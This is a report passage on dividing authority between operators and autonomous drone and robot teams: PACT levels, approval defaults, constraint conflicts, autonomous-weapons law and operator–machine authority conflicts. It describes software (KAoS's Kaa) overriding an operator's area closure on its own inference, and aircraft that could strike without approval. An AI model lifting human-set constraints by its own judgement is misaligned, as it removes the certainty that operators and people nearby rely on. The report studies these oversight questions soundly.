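QinetiQ's agents, which organised the aircraft in the 2007 flights, used a scheme called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks). It came from a British Ministry of Defence project on aids for fast-jet pilots. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, present it as a set of contracts between pilot and computer. For each task, the pilot agrees how much the computer may do, and the computer stays within the agreement. There are six levels:

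| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | At call | Advises if the pilot asks | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Advisory | Advises unasked | Accepts the advice or not, and acts |
| 3 | In support | Advises, and acts once the pilot authorises it | Authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Acts on its own advice unless the pilot revokes it | Revokes the action if necessary |
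| 5 | Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt |

The names of levels 1 to 4 are terms for the support that one army unit gives another, so military users already have a sense of what they mean. PACT has no counterpart to the top step of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the pilot can interrupt even at level 5. In the terms used above, the pilot always keeps pre-emption.

Pilots can rely on their usual default levels, choose levels while planning the flight, or change them in the air by voice, touch screen or buttons on the stick and throttle. They can also agree on rules by which the level changes automatically. Taylor and colleagues give the example of releasing chaff, the metal strips that confuse enemy radar. The default is level 5. In certain circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level may drop to 4, 2 or 0, but never to 3 or 1. The software can thus change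 the level, but only in ways the pilot has approved in advance. This partly answers Tessier and Dehais's complaints that scales of automation fix everybody's role at each level and rarely include rules for switching levels.

Contracts also offer a way to deal with an operator who cannot respond. Since the late 1980s, researchers had considered a "safety net" that would take over from a pilot who had blacked out or lost all sense of direction. Pilots accepted the idea guardedly and disliked giving a computer the power to override them. Under PACT, the pilot can consent before take-off to flight recovery rising to level 4 if the monitoring software finds strong signs of incapacity. Detecting incapacity remains the weak point. A pilot who is disoriented and unaware of it may have a normal heart rate and speak normally, so the software has to rely on the aircraft's own motion. It lacks even that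 evidence when the operator is supervising drones from a desk.

PACT began with one pilot in one cockpit, and a team of vehicles raises more requests. If each of the six vehicles at the port raised one level 3 request every five minutes, the operator would face 72 an hour, or one every 50 seconds. Most tasks would have to be set at level 4 or 5, with level 3 reserved for the few that need a person's consent.

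### What happened when agents asked for approval

Operators of QinetiQ's system had trouble with level 3, although it seems like the careful choice. Baxter and colleagues found that operators felt pressured to answer requests for approval, refused when they were unsure, and were then annoyed when the proposal did not come back.

All three reactions are reasonable. An unanswered request blocks an aircraft, so operators find it hard to leave on the screen while they finish something else. Refusing is the quickest way to clear it, and also seems the safest to an operator who has not had time to study the proposal. But an operator who refuses may only mean "not now". The software records the answer as "no", so the agent does not ask again, and the operator is left waiting for another chance to decide.

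With only a yes-or-no button, an operator cannot tell an agent why they refused its proposal. Suppose an agent at the port proposes a second pass over a damaged shed. The operator may think the pass pointless, want it after the helicopter has left, or want another aircraft to fly it. Only the first is a reason to drop the idea. An agent that repeated every refused proposal would not drop useful ones, but it would soon become a nuisance.

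The QinetiQ team redesigned the exchange around goals that the operator and the agents hold jointly, an idea close to the theory of joint intention on which STEAM relies. The operator considers whether both sides want the shed surveyed again, and a proposal is only one way of doing it. If the operator rejects the proposal, the goal can remain, and the agent has a reason to look for another way or a better moment. The operator ends the matter by dropping the goal.

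The redesign adds one demand on the operator because joint goals stay open until someone closes them. The display has to list these goals, and someone has to prune the list. This is still better than a dialogue box that disappears for good, because the operator can return to the list when there is time.

### When nobody answers

Even with joint goals, some questions go unanswered, so the software needs a default. In PACT, silence blocks the action at level 3 and lets it proceed at level 4. The better default depends on how likely the action is to be wrong and how much harm would result from wrongly blocking it or wrongly letting it proceed.

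Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *C* the cost of carrying out a wrong action, and *M* the cost of missing a right one. Acting then has an average cost of *pC*, and refusing has an average cost of (1 − *p*)*M*. Refusal is the better default when

*p* > *M* / (*C* + *M*)

Suppose an aircraft asks to cross an area that a rescue crew may still be using, and there is a 10% chance that crossing is wrong. The designer scores the harm of a wrong crossing as 20 and the harm of a needless detour as 1. The expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 if the crossing is allowed and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it is refused, so refusal is the better default. Allowing the crossing would become the better default only if the chance of error fell below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

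Other requests in the same mission come out differently:

| Request | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Cost if missed | Acting | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross an area people may be using | 10% | 20 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Photograph a shed again | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Return to base with a low battery | 10% | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 18 |

A single default for all unanswered requests would be a mistake. If silence always meant refusal, an aircraft could run out of power while waiting for permission to return.

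Designers should estimate *p* from the requests that people leave unanswered, because these can be more likely to be wrong than requests in general. Suppose 4 in 100 requests to cross the area are wrong. That is below the threshold, so acting looks better than refusing. But if the operator quickly approves 60 obvious requests, all of them right, the 40 left unanswered include all 4 wrong ones. The chance of error among them is then 10%, which makes refusal the better choice.

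A broken radio link also produces silence, but that silence carries no information about the request. The software can distinguish the two kinds of silence if the operator's display confirms each request it receives. If the delay is acceptable, a third choice is for the vehicle to do something harmless, such as hovering, and keep the question open for as long as its battery lasts.

### Who may lift a constraint

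Lifting a constraint calls for more care than approving a single action, because it allows every action the constraint was blocking, for every vehicle it covered. It also calls for more care than adding a prohibition, which never allows a new action.

The developers of KAoS gave some of this power to software. Their component Kaa (short for KAoS adjustable autonomy) changes permissions automatically, within policies that people have set. Despite its name, it is a form of adaptive autonomy in the terms used above, because the machine makes the change. Johnson and colleagues tried it in a project on security robots for transport sites. An operator had closed an area to robots. When Kaa detected a fire inside, it overrode the closure and let in the robots that could help. The override applied only to that one situation, and the rule stayed in place.

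In the same project, Kaa changed what the robots were allowed to do as the threat level then published by the US government moved from green through yellow to red. People had written a set of rules for each level and officials announced the level, so Kaa only had to switch between sets. The fire required more judgement, because Kaa had to infer from its own information that there was an emergency. Its developers intended it to weigh such choices with influence diagrams, which link uncertain facts, possible actions and the value of their outcomes.

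One argument for Kaa's power is that a fire spreads while a robot waits at the boundary for an operator who is busy or out of radio contact. Another is that rules written in a hurry leave things out. Someone who closes an area probably has no objection to a robot with an extinguisher and just did not think of it. Johnson and colleagues observe that anyone who has worked with robots has run into a constraint that needed a way round it. An official exception with written conditions is better than an improvised one.

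However, a closure gives a weaker assurance if software can lift it. The pilot of the rescue helicopter at the port needs to know that no robot will enter the landing zone, and an exception for fires detected by software removes that certainty. The exception also depends on the detector's accuracy. Suppose a fire breaks out in a closed area in one shift out of 200, and the detector catches 95% of fires and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other shifts. Over 20,000 shifts there would be 100 fires, 95 correct alarms and 199 false ones. About two-thirds of the overrides would therefore let robots into a closed area when there was no fire.

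Whether this is acceptable depends on the reason for the closure. The 199 needless visits in 20,000 shifts hardly matter if the operator closed the area to keep robots out of the cleaners' way, but they matter a great deal if a moving robot would endanger people there. The person who writes a constraint usually knows the reason for it, and so is best placed to record who may lift it. The entries "nobody but me", "any operator" and "software, in case of fire" would cover most of the rules at the port.

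A written exception is a middle option. KAoS can express "no robot may enter unless there is an emergency". A person has then made the decision beforehand, and the software only detects whether the condition holds. This is easier to defend than an override that software works out by weighing consequences, though both rely on the same detector. Software that weighs consequences can respond to situations that nobody foresaw, which is useful but also dangerous.

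Exceptions can also put the machine at more risk. Most drones return to their launch point when the battery is low. Agrawal and colleagues describe an idea, from discussions with the US Navy, for using floating drones when someone falls overboard. If a drone finds the person and no rescuer or other drone is nearby, the software switches off the automatic return. The drone stays until its battery fails, then lands on the water and serves as a beacon. A human may still switch the return back on. The default suits the situation because the person overboard matters more than the drone and there may be no time to ask. It is also right that a human can overrule the software, since they may have learned that a ship is already on its way.

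### Several people, and vehicles that join midway

The discussion so far has involved one operator, but in a large rescue several people have a claim on the vehicles and need to divide authority among themselves. In the river rescue, a drone commander confirms that a drone should keep tracking a victim, checks that its battery will last and recalls the other drones. An incident commander confirms the sighting and directs the people in the boat. This works as long as each commander directs only their own resources. If the incident commander wants the other drones to stay while the drone commander is recalling them, one commander needs pre-emption over the drones, and both should know beforehand who has it.

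Vehicles come and go as well, and some belong to allies. At Imperial College London, Asmare, Dulay and colleagues (2006), in *Management Architecture and Mission Specification for Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a scheme that ties authority to roles. Their example is a team of four vehicles that searches a house for explosives and dangerous chemicals before soldiers go in. The commander is a crewed vehicle, surveyors map the rooms, and an aggregator combines their maps. A vehicle that comes into radio range joins as follows:

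1. A discovery program detects it and receives its credentials, which are signed certificates of the organisation it belongs to.
2. The team checks the certificates, so that an enemy vehicle cannot pose as a member.
3. The team compares the vehicle's equipment with what each role requires. A surveyor needs a video camera and a chemical sensor, and an aggregator needs enough computing power.
4. The vehicle receives the tasks and constraints that belong to its role.

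Authorisations then apply between roles. Surveyors may send maps to the aggregator, and the commander may switch surveyors into other modes, for example to relay radio messages when some of them are moving out of range. During the mission the commander can send new constraints or turn existing ones on and off. Because the rules name roles, the commander does not have to rewrite them when one surveyor replaces another.

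One of the sample rules assigns the commander's role too freely, to any vehicle with valid credentials and a long-range radio. This does no harm in the example, which has only one command vehicle, but in a larger operation an allied drone with a long-range radio would meet both conditions and could take command of the team. A certificate that proves who a vehicle belongs to does not prove that it has the right to give orders, so the rule should require proof of both.

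Asmare and colleagues plan to limit allies' access. A vehicle that the team does not fully trust would get a restricted version of a role, with access to only some of the team's services. It would hold only the encryption key for its own role, so it could not read the rest of the team's messages. If an enemy captured a vehicle, or a vehicle began to behave strangely, the others would cut it off and change their keys.

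It is hard to tell when to change the keys, because a surveyor can go silent when it is behind a thick wall or when it has been captured. Changing the keys after every silence locks out the team's own vehicles whenever the radio fades, but waiting may give an enemy time to listen in or send orders. The scheme still counts a vehicle that is briefly out of range as a member, which is sensible for radio but leaves the risk from a captured vehicle open. Asmare and colleagues were still investigating security when they wrote, and they reported no trial of the scheme.

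Credentials also help when one operator takes over from another. The danger at a handover is that for a moment two people have authority over an aircraft, or nobody has. A careful sequence would look like this:

1. The new operator proves their identity and role to the supervisory agent.
2. The supervisory agent shows them the constraints in force, with the author of each, and any requests that still await an answer.
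3. The new operator accepts. From then on the vehicles obey only commands that carry the new operator's credentials.
4. Each vehicle confirms the change, and the old operator stays on duty until the last one has done so.

A constraint remains in force after the person who wrote it goes off duty, and if only that person may lift it, the team must work under it until they return. Authority to lift a constraint should therefore belong to a role, such as "operator on duty", unless there is a good reason to assign it to a named person. Responsibility for answering a pending request should also belong to a role. Otherwise, the request may time out while each operator assumes that the other is dealing with it.

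### Legal limits on delegating force

Designers and operators may divide authority as they like for most tasks, but law and military policy restrict what a commander may leave to software in the use of force.

The debate concerns weapons that, once a person activates them, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the definition depends on what a weapon does. An autonomous weapon therefore need not use AI. A drone that a person steers and fires remotely does not qualify. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

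No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These duties require judgements about a particular situation. A commander who releases a weapon for hours over a wide area has to make those judgements in advance, with little idea of who will be there. Limits on area, duration and type of target make the judgements easier, and a guard can enforce such limits.

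The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot. Most new autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and another before use. Exceptions include certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack. The directive also calls for weapons that finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or ask the operator before continuing. In this report's terms, that is a constraint with a permission requirement. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon can revise it or, in urgent cases, waive the reviews.

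States have not yet agreed on international rules for autonomous weapons, and rules are unlikely to come soon. At a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, they agreed to spend two years working out an instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in October.

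The conference chose "develop" for the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Most countries favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrictions on the rest. For now, the decision places no new duty on anyone who builds or commands such a team.

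These limits affect the choice of PACT level. In QinetiQ's flights, the pilot had to authorise the attack, which corresponds to level 3. If designers moved the same task to level 4, the aircraft would attack unless the pilot objected in time. If the pilot was busy or the radio had failed, the aircraft would select and strike a target without any person's approval, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. An aircraft at level 3 could also fit that definition if an operator approved attacks on "any armoured vehicle in this square" and left the aircraft to find them.

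Anews points out that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack, and an aircraft at level 3 may look identical from the ground to one at level 4. Supervisory agents can therefore serve a legal purpose as well as a control one, by logging who approved what and under which constraints. This difficulty is also a strong reason not to let software such as Kaa change the rules for approving attacks. Otherwise, a rule that loosened permissions as the threat level rose could take the decision to fire away from people in the middle of a mission, without anyone having chosen that.

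## When constraints contradict each other

People authorised to set constraints can set some that no vehicle can obey together. Usually each constraint is sensible but addresses a different problem. Computer scientists met this difficulty in the early 1990s, when organisations began writing rules for the software that managed their networks. Moffett and Sloman (1994), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, argue that two rules can conflict only where they overlap, for example when they bind the same agent or concern the same equipment.

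Many overlaps are harmless. In *Conflict analysis for management policies*, Lupu and Sloman (1997) consider it neither possible nor desirable to prevent them all, and describe a tool that helps pick out the ones a user needs to see. At the port, the battery rule and the relay rule both apply to the relay aircraft, but they conflict only when its battery runs low.

### Direct, indirect and collective conflicts

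In a direct conflict, one constraint requires an action that another forbids. For example, a standing rule might require ground robots to leave the quays by the access road at dusk, but the operator has closed that road to all vehicles. A program can find this conflict without any information about roads, because both constraints refer to the same vehicles, action and place.

Moffett and Sloman regard a conflict between an obligation and a prohibition as less serious than one between a permission and a prohibition. A guard has no basis for a decision when one rule permits an action and another forbids it, but if one rule requires the action and another forbids it, the guard blocks it. Their examples come from accounting, where the result is an unsigned cheque. But an aircraft whose guard blocks the flight home will crash when its battery runs out.

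An indirect conflict appears only through consequences, resources or timing. Suppose two aircraft must both recharge between 14:00 and 15:00, each needs 40 minutes, and the base has one charger. Neither rule mentions the other aircraft. Software needs the number of chargers and the charging time to find the conflict.

In a collective conflict, each vehicle obeys its own constraints but the team breaks a shared one. Myers and Morley give the example of an instruction to keep two helicopters in reserve for evacuations. If a team has four helicopters and three emergencies arrive at once, three may leave, each within its own rules, and only one remains. The port's battery rule could cause the same kind of conflict. Aircraft that take off together run low on battery together, so if they all went home as the rule requires, the team would break a requirement to keep at least two aircraft surveying.

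### The relay aircraft at 24%

The relay aircraft's conflict is indirect, because its two duties clash only if the base is somewhere other than the breakwater. Some figures make the consequences easier to follow:

- The aircraft took off with a full battery and uses 1% a minute, so it reaches 24% after 76 minutes.
- The flight home takes six minutes.
- None of the other three aircraft has enough charge to reach the breakwater and stay there.
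- The two ground robots are behind damaged buildings, and need eight minutes to drive back to where the base can reach them without a relay.

If another aircraft could take over the relay duty, the supervisory agent would transfer it and the conflict would disappear. Whether the two rules conflict therefore depends on the state of the whole team as well as on the rules.

### Finding conflicts before the mission

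A planner could have found this conflict before take-off with simple arithmetic. If the survey takes 100 minutes and the relay aircraft must leave after 75, another aircraft has to relieve it, and the planner could have kept one charged and ready. Early rule-checking software mostly compared rules with one another and did not predict conflicts of this kind.

KAoS does the comparison with a theorem prover, a program that derives logical consequences from definitions. According to Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, it sorts the rules by precedence and compares each one with every rule below it. Two rules conflict if they meet both of these conditions:

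1. Their types are incompatible. One permits what the other forbids, one requires what the other waives, or one requires what the other forbids.
2. The actions they cover overlap. The theorem prover can establish this even if one rule concerns "any vehicle" and the other a particular model of robot.

Whether KAoS detects a conflict can depend on how a rule is phrased. It would not detect the port conflict as the operator wrote it, because both rules are requirements and two requirements never meet the first condition. If the operator had instead forbidden the relay aircraft from leaving the breakwater, the theorem prover could detect the conflict, provided that the ontology lists returning to base as a way of leaving.

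In *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) acknowledge other gaps. The software did not detect duties that together needed more resources than an agent had. It also missed prohibitions that are formally compatible but together rule out every option. For example, if one rule bans messages within a group and another bans messages to outsiders, the members cannot communicate at all.

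On a desktop computer of the time, KAoS took less than 16 seconds to load its basic vocabulary and usually less than 340 milliseconds to add a rule, so an operator could add rules during a mission. More recently, Wu and colleagues needed 332 milliseconds with a general-purpose reasoner to work out which constraints applied to a robot team, and 0.06 milliseconds with a simpler, specialised program that gave the same answers in 72 tests.

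Comparing rules in pairs limits the computation but misses conflicts that arise only among three or more. Suppose the operator forbids flight over the sheds, over the water and over the access road. An aircraft can get home under any two of these bans but not under all three. With 40 rules there are 780 pairs to compare, 9,880 groups of three, and more than a trillion groups of any size. Having a planner search for one plan that satisfies every rule is usually more practical. If it finds one, the rules are compatible under the conditions used for planning, though they may still conflict if the wind changes or an aircraft fails.

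### Finding conflicts during the mission

TIGER, the disaster-relief prototype, looks for conflicts only when an agent has to respond to an event. It checks each plan the agent could use against the operator's preferences and detects a conflict when one preference is for the plan and another is against it. This takes little computing, since an agent with six possible plans and 40 preferences needs at most 240 comparisons. The check finds only these direct conflicts. Myers and Morley left conflicts that arise from a plan's later effects for future work.

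A more general test for a guard or safety filter is to check whether the set of allowed actions is empty. The filter that Wu and colleagues built for warehouse robots does this 20 times a second. It reports a conflict when the robot could satisfy each constraint separately but no acceleration satisfies all of them. The check takes at most about six milliseconds and doesn't require a list of the ways rules can clash.

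However, the test gives very little warning. In the simulations, all 466 violations that the researchers traced began within a second after a conflict involving one of the robots concerned. A robot can react in that time, but an operator cannot. Conflicts that develop more slowly give more warning. At the port, the supervisory agent could update a forecast of each aircraft's battery level every minute and report the relay problem while another aircraft still had enough charge to help.

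### Deciding which constraint gives way

Precedence rules settle a conflict by deciding in advance which constraint prevails. Lupu and Sloman value them because they reduce the number of conflicts that a user has to deal with. The usual methods send the relay aircraft to quite different fates:

| Method | Assumption | Relay aircraft | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | The battery rule ranks first | Leaves at once and lands with 18% | Lose the link for eight minutes |
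| Higher authority | The battery rule comes from the aviation regulator | Leaves at once and lands with 18% | Lose the link for eight minutes |
| Newer rule | The operator renewed the relay order ten minutes ago | Stays, and falls into the harbour after 24 minutes | Keep the link while they drive back |
| More specific rule | A waiver lets the relay aircraft stay until 15% | Stays for nine minutes, and then the conflict returns | Keep the link while they drive back |
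| Least total violation | A minute without the link counts twice as much as a minute of late return | Stays for eight minutes and lands with 10% | Keep the link while they drive back |

A fixed priority order is the easiest to predict, but it has to suit every situation. *Policy Analysis for Drone Systems* (Karafili, Lupu and colleagues, 2017) instead lets the order change with the context, and applies this method to case studies of military and rescue drones. For example, the battery rule might rank first during a survey but second while the relay carries a rescue crew's only radio link.

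When two rules conflict, preferring the newer one respects a change of mind. But KAoS, which uses priority numbers and the time of each rule's last update, would also treat a rule as newer after someone corrected a small detail in it. Preferring the rule from the higher authority avoids this problem if the software records who issued each rule. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) points out that neither method works when the source and date are missing.

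Preferring the more specific rule works when one rule is an exception to another. It can't settle the conflict between the relay and battery rules until someone writes the waiver, because the relay rule is specific about the aircraft and the battery rule about the situation, so neither is a special case of the other. Even with the waiver, the two duties conflict again at 15%, and the operator has to specify which one ends.

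Another common method lets a prohibition override a permission. It does not help the relay aircraft, since neither rule is a permission, but it would settle whether the aircraft with medical supplies may enter the helicopter's landing zone. *Precedence*, a lecture slide from Imperial College London, notes that this method allows no exceptions, although people need the method to withdraw someone's access. Moffett and Sloman describe a compromise in which specific permissions override general prohibitions, and a few mandatory prohibitions override everything. The medical aircraft could then enter areas that are closed by default but not the landing zone.

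When two rules conflict, KAoS trims the lower-ranking one as little as possible. If the landing-zone closure ranks above the medical permission, KAoS cuts the landing zone out of the permission and leaves the aircraft free to enter other closed areas. It also keeps a reference to the original rule so it can restore the full permission later.

The last row of the table comes from a small calculation. Let *T* be the number of minutes that the aircraft stays, from 0 to 8. If each minute of late return costs 1 and each minute without the link costs 2, then

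total violation = *T* + 2(8 − *T*) = 16 − *T*

The total is lowest at *T* = 8. If the costs were swapped, the aircraft would leave at once. The method can find compromises that a strict ranking rules out, but someone has to choose the weights, and operators may find it hard to predict their effects.

The software can also refer the conflict to the operator. KAoS lets the operator remove a rule, change the priorities, trim a rule, or split it so that each part gets its own priority. The relay aircraft has time to ask, because it can wait up to 18 minutes and still reach the base. It should still have a default, such as leaving at 10%, in case nobody answers. The large advantage of referral over precedence is that the operator can change the situation as well as the rules. Here the obvious move is to call the ground robots back immediately and keep the relay in place until they are out.

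### Two supervisory agents and one aircraft

Conflicts are harder to find when the constraints come from different supervisory agents, since each agent's own constraints may be consistent. Moffett and Sloman describe a computer that a maintenance manager must take out of service while a scheduler needs it running. They suggest ensuring that the two duties never apply at the same time. At the port, the task-assignment agent could suspend an aircraft's duties whenever the charging agent has it on the ground.

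Without such coordination, the agents can cause a deadlock, in which each waits for the other. Suppose a survey agent forbids aircraft 2 to leave the west quay until another aircraft arrives to finish the photographs. A traffic agent forbids any other aircraft to enter that airspace until aircraft 2 has left. Both rules are reasonable, and every guard enforces them correctly, but aircraft 2 hovers over the quay while its replacement waits outside. A time limit on either rule would end the deadlock. The agents could also publish the condition that lifts each constraint, so that software can look for circular dependencies.

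Repeatedly switching between contradictory orders can drain a vehicle's battery. Suppose an energy agent sends the relay aircraft home at 24% charge, and a communications agent orders it back as soon as the ground robots lose their link. If the newer order always prevails, the aircraft turns round each time one agent overrides the other. After 18 minutes of this, it no longer has enough charge to get home.

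A ranking of rules prevents this particular loop if both agents use the same one. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) explains that a consistent ranking prevents circular preferences, so the software cannot prefer leaving to staying and also staying to leaving. Even with a shared ranking, a battery reading that wavers between 24.9% and 25.1% could switch the return duty on and off. Designers can avoid that with two thresholds, so that an aircraft must return below 25% and becomes available again only above, say, 60%.

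A vehicle in two groups can also inherit opposite defaults, with one group allowing any action unless a rule forbids it and the other allowing only actions that a rule permits. In KAoS, each group can have a priority number, and the guard uses the default of the higher-priority group.

Moffett and Sloman warn that a system cannot detect or resolve a conflict by itself if the same vehicle appears in the software under two names. If an allied team registers its drone as "Red 2" and the port's team lists it as "aircraft 5", one rule can order Red 2 to hover while another orders aircraft 5 to land, and the rules will appear to apply to different vehicles. Each vehicle therefore needs one identity that every supervisory agent uses.

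### Ranking and relaxing rules since 2025

In recent work, researchers treat conflict between constraints as normal and try to choose the least bad plan. Much of this work concerns single self-driving cars. One approach uses a rulebook, which ranks rules by importance and measures how badly a plan breaks each one. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) allows one rule to outrank another, equal it, or be incomparable with it. A supervisory agent could refer choices between incomparable rules to the operator and settle other conflicts itself.

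*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) ranks rules strictly by importance. In its example, a car is behind a broken-down vehicle and can make progress only by leaving its lane. The planner combines each plan's violations into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In decimal form, a plan that breaks three ranked rules by 0, 3 and 7 scores 037, and one that breaks them by 1, 0 and 0 scores 100. The planner picks the plan with the lower score, so no improvement on a lower-ranked rule can make up for a worse violation of a higher-ranked one.

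Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, object that a fixed order prevents trade-offs that depend on the situation. They also want to avoid freezing, the usual fallback when a planner finds no legal manoeuvre, and cite reports of robotaxis that blocked an ambulance. Their method has two stages:

1. It keeps the non-negotiable rules strict and finds the smallest total relaxation of the others that makes some plan possible.
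2. It compares plans with that total, or a slightly larger one, by their consequences, such as the risk of a collision.

The second stage matters because several plans often tie in the first. If a minute of late return and a minute without the link carry the same penalty at the port, the total penalty is 8 however long the relay aircraft stays. The supervisory agent then needs another criterion for choosing, such as the harm a robot might do while out of contact. Wu and Lyu demonstrated the method in a driving case study with one controlled vehicle.

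Research on teams has made less progress with conflicts. *Hierarchical Temporal Logic Task and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) defines incompatible specifications but then considers only compatible ones. Wu and colleagues do allow for conflict. When no acceleration satisfies every constraint, their filter looks for one that keeps the shortfalls small, with a heavy penalty on each. They also trained a controller to steer the robots away from situations in which conflicts arise. It practised only with familiar types of robot and cargo, and they then compared it with an ordinary controller behind the same filter:

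| Simulated team | Runs with a violation, ordinary controller | Runs with a violation, trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| 8 robots, familiar types | 22% | 12% |
| 8 robots, some of new types | 20% | 11% |
| 8 robots, new pairings of robot and cargo | 40% | 26% |
| 32 robots | 70% | 65% |

Training nearly halved the share of runs with a violation for the first two teams but helped much less with 32 robots. The filter still does not rank its constraints, so when they conflict, it penalises a shortfall in keeping away from a person as heavily as an equal shortfall in avoiding a restricted zone. Wu and colleagues list priorities that favour people among their next steps.

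## When the operator and the machine disagree

Contradictory rules can leave a vehicle stuck even when everyone agrees about the mission. In an authority conflict, the operator and a software agent pursue incompatible aims with the same resource, such as a vehicle's steering. Each may have good reasons but no information about the other's.

### How an authority conflict starts

Many authority conflicts start when one side changes the plan and the other doesn't notice. Suppose an operator is manually steering a ground robot to look under a fallen roof. The robot's software detects a low battery and turns the robot back towards base. If the operator misses the message about the change, the robot seems to be malfunctioning.

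Two parties with the same goal can still conflict if at least one of them misjudges the situation. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais give the example of two agents that control an aircraft's height and both aim for 5,000 feet. One estimates the current height at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000, so the first commands a descent and the second a climb. This is a knowledge conflict. In a logical conflict, the goals are opposed. In a physical conflict, the goals are compatible but together require too much of a resource, such as engine thrust for a steep climb and a tight turn. Correct information may end a knowledge conflict, but the other kinds last until at least one party gives something up.

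When the operator and the machine can both take over the steering, each can keep overriding the other with no information about the reason for the other's actions. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which the struggle absorbs the operator's attention, so the operator misses the information that would explain the machine's behaviour, and the struggle continues. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, which means concentrating so hard on one display or task that one overlooks alarms and other displays. Tessier and Dehais cite a report by France's air accident investigators that attributed more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to it.

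### The Toulouse experiment

Researchers in Toulouse staged such a struggle with a real robot. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, describe a test with 13 French defence staff who had operated robots before. Each participant sat indoors, out of sight of the robot, and supervised it on a screen with a large panoramic video. The mission lasted about four minutes:

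1. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a metal target with a short message on each side.
2. Near the target, the participant took over with a joystick to compare the two messages. The camera had to be within 1.5 metres to read them.
3. During this task, an experimenter triggered a simulated battery failure. The robot switched to automatic mode and headed for its base.
4. The participant could take over again by moving the joystick, but the robot drove off whenever they released it.

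The change was visible on the screen. The battery icon turned orange with a "Low battery" message, the word "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission line changed to "Back to base". The participants should have been ready for this, because the researchers had told them that a low battery was one of four possible hazards, instructed them to let the robot go home if it happened, and made them practise each hazard once.

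Even so, nine of the 13 kept trying to identify the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but they reported noticing none of the three signs, although they had 50 seconds to do so. The other four soon noticed the failure and let the robot go. An eye tracker and a heart monitor recorded both groups during the conflict:

| | Nine who fought the robot | Four who let it go |
|---|---|---|
| Average heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats a minute | 3.2 beats a minute |
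| Share of viewing time on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of screen areas looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Looked at the battery icon | None | All |

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the conflict. The four who had let the robot go had nothing left to steer, so their heart rates could fall and they were free to look around the screen. However, the nine also had higher heart rates and looked at fewer areas of the screen than when they were steering before the failure, which steering alone does not easily explain.

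The four had also looked around the screen more before the failure, so some people may simply be less prone to tunnelling. With only four people in the group, this is weak evidence.

*Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) reports that 10 of 14 participants persisted. A 2011 paper reports that 8 of 12 did. Four people let the robot go in both papers, so the two probably describe largely the same sessions with different exclusions. If so, adding their figures together would count some people twice.

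The 2010 account also shows that operators can look at a warning without understanding it. Seven of the ten who persisted glanced at one or two of the signs. The four who understood each looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign, and they resolved the conflict in 6 to 35 seconds.

### Finding conflicts with Petri nets

Designers can find some of these conflicts before an operator runs into them by using a Petri net, a diagram of states and the moves between them. Circles called places represent states or conditions, and a token in a place shows that its state or condition currently applies. Bars called transitions represent moves. A transition can fire only when every place leading into it holds a token and the right event occurs. It then removes those tokens and puts tokens in the places that follow. If a transition can never fire again, that part of the net is deadlocked.

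Pizziol and colleagues drew a Petri net of a July 2011 incident with Ressac, the French aerospace laboratory Onera's uncrewed helicopter. The helicopter was to fly to waypoints alpha, beta and gamma in turn. One half of the net shows which leg of the flight the software is on, and the other half shows which leg the crew's procedure has reached. The procedure moves to the second leg only if a message reports arrival at alpha while the autopilot place holds a token.

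| What happened | Software | Crew's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The helicopter flew towards alpha on autopilot | Leg 1 | Leg 1 |
| It began to rain, and the safety pilot took manual control | Leg 1 | Leg 1, autopilot token removed |
| While trying to land, the pilot happened to fly over alpha | Leg 2 | Leg 1, because the message had no effect without the token |
| The rain stopped, and the pilot switched the autopilot back on | Leg 2 | Leg 1, autopilot token restored |
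| The helicopter headed for beta | Leg 2 | Leg 1, with no way to move on |

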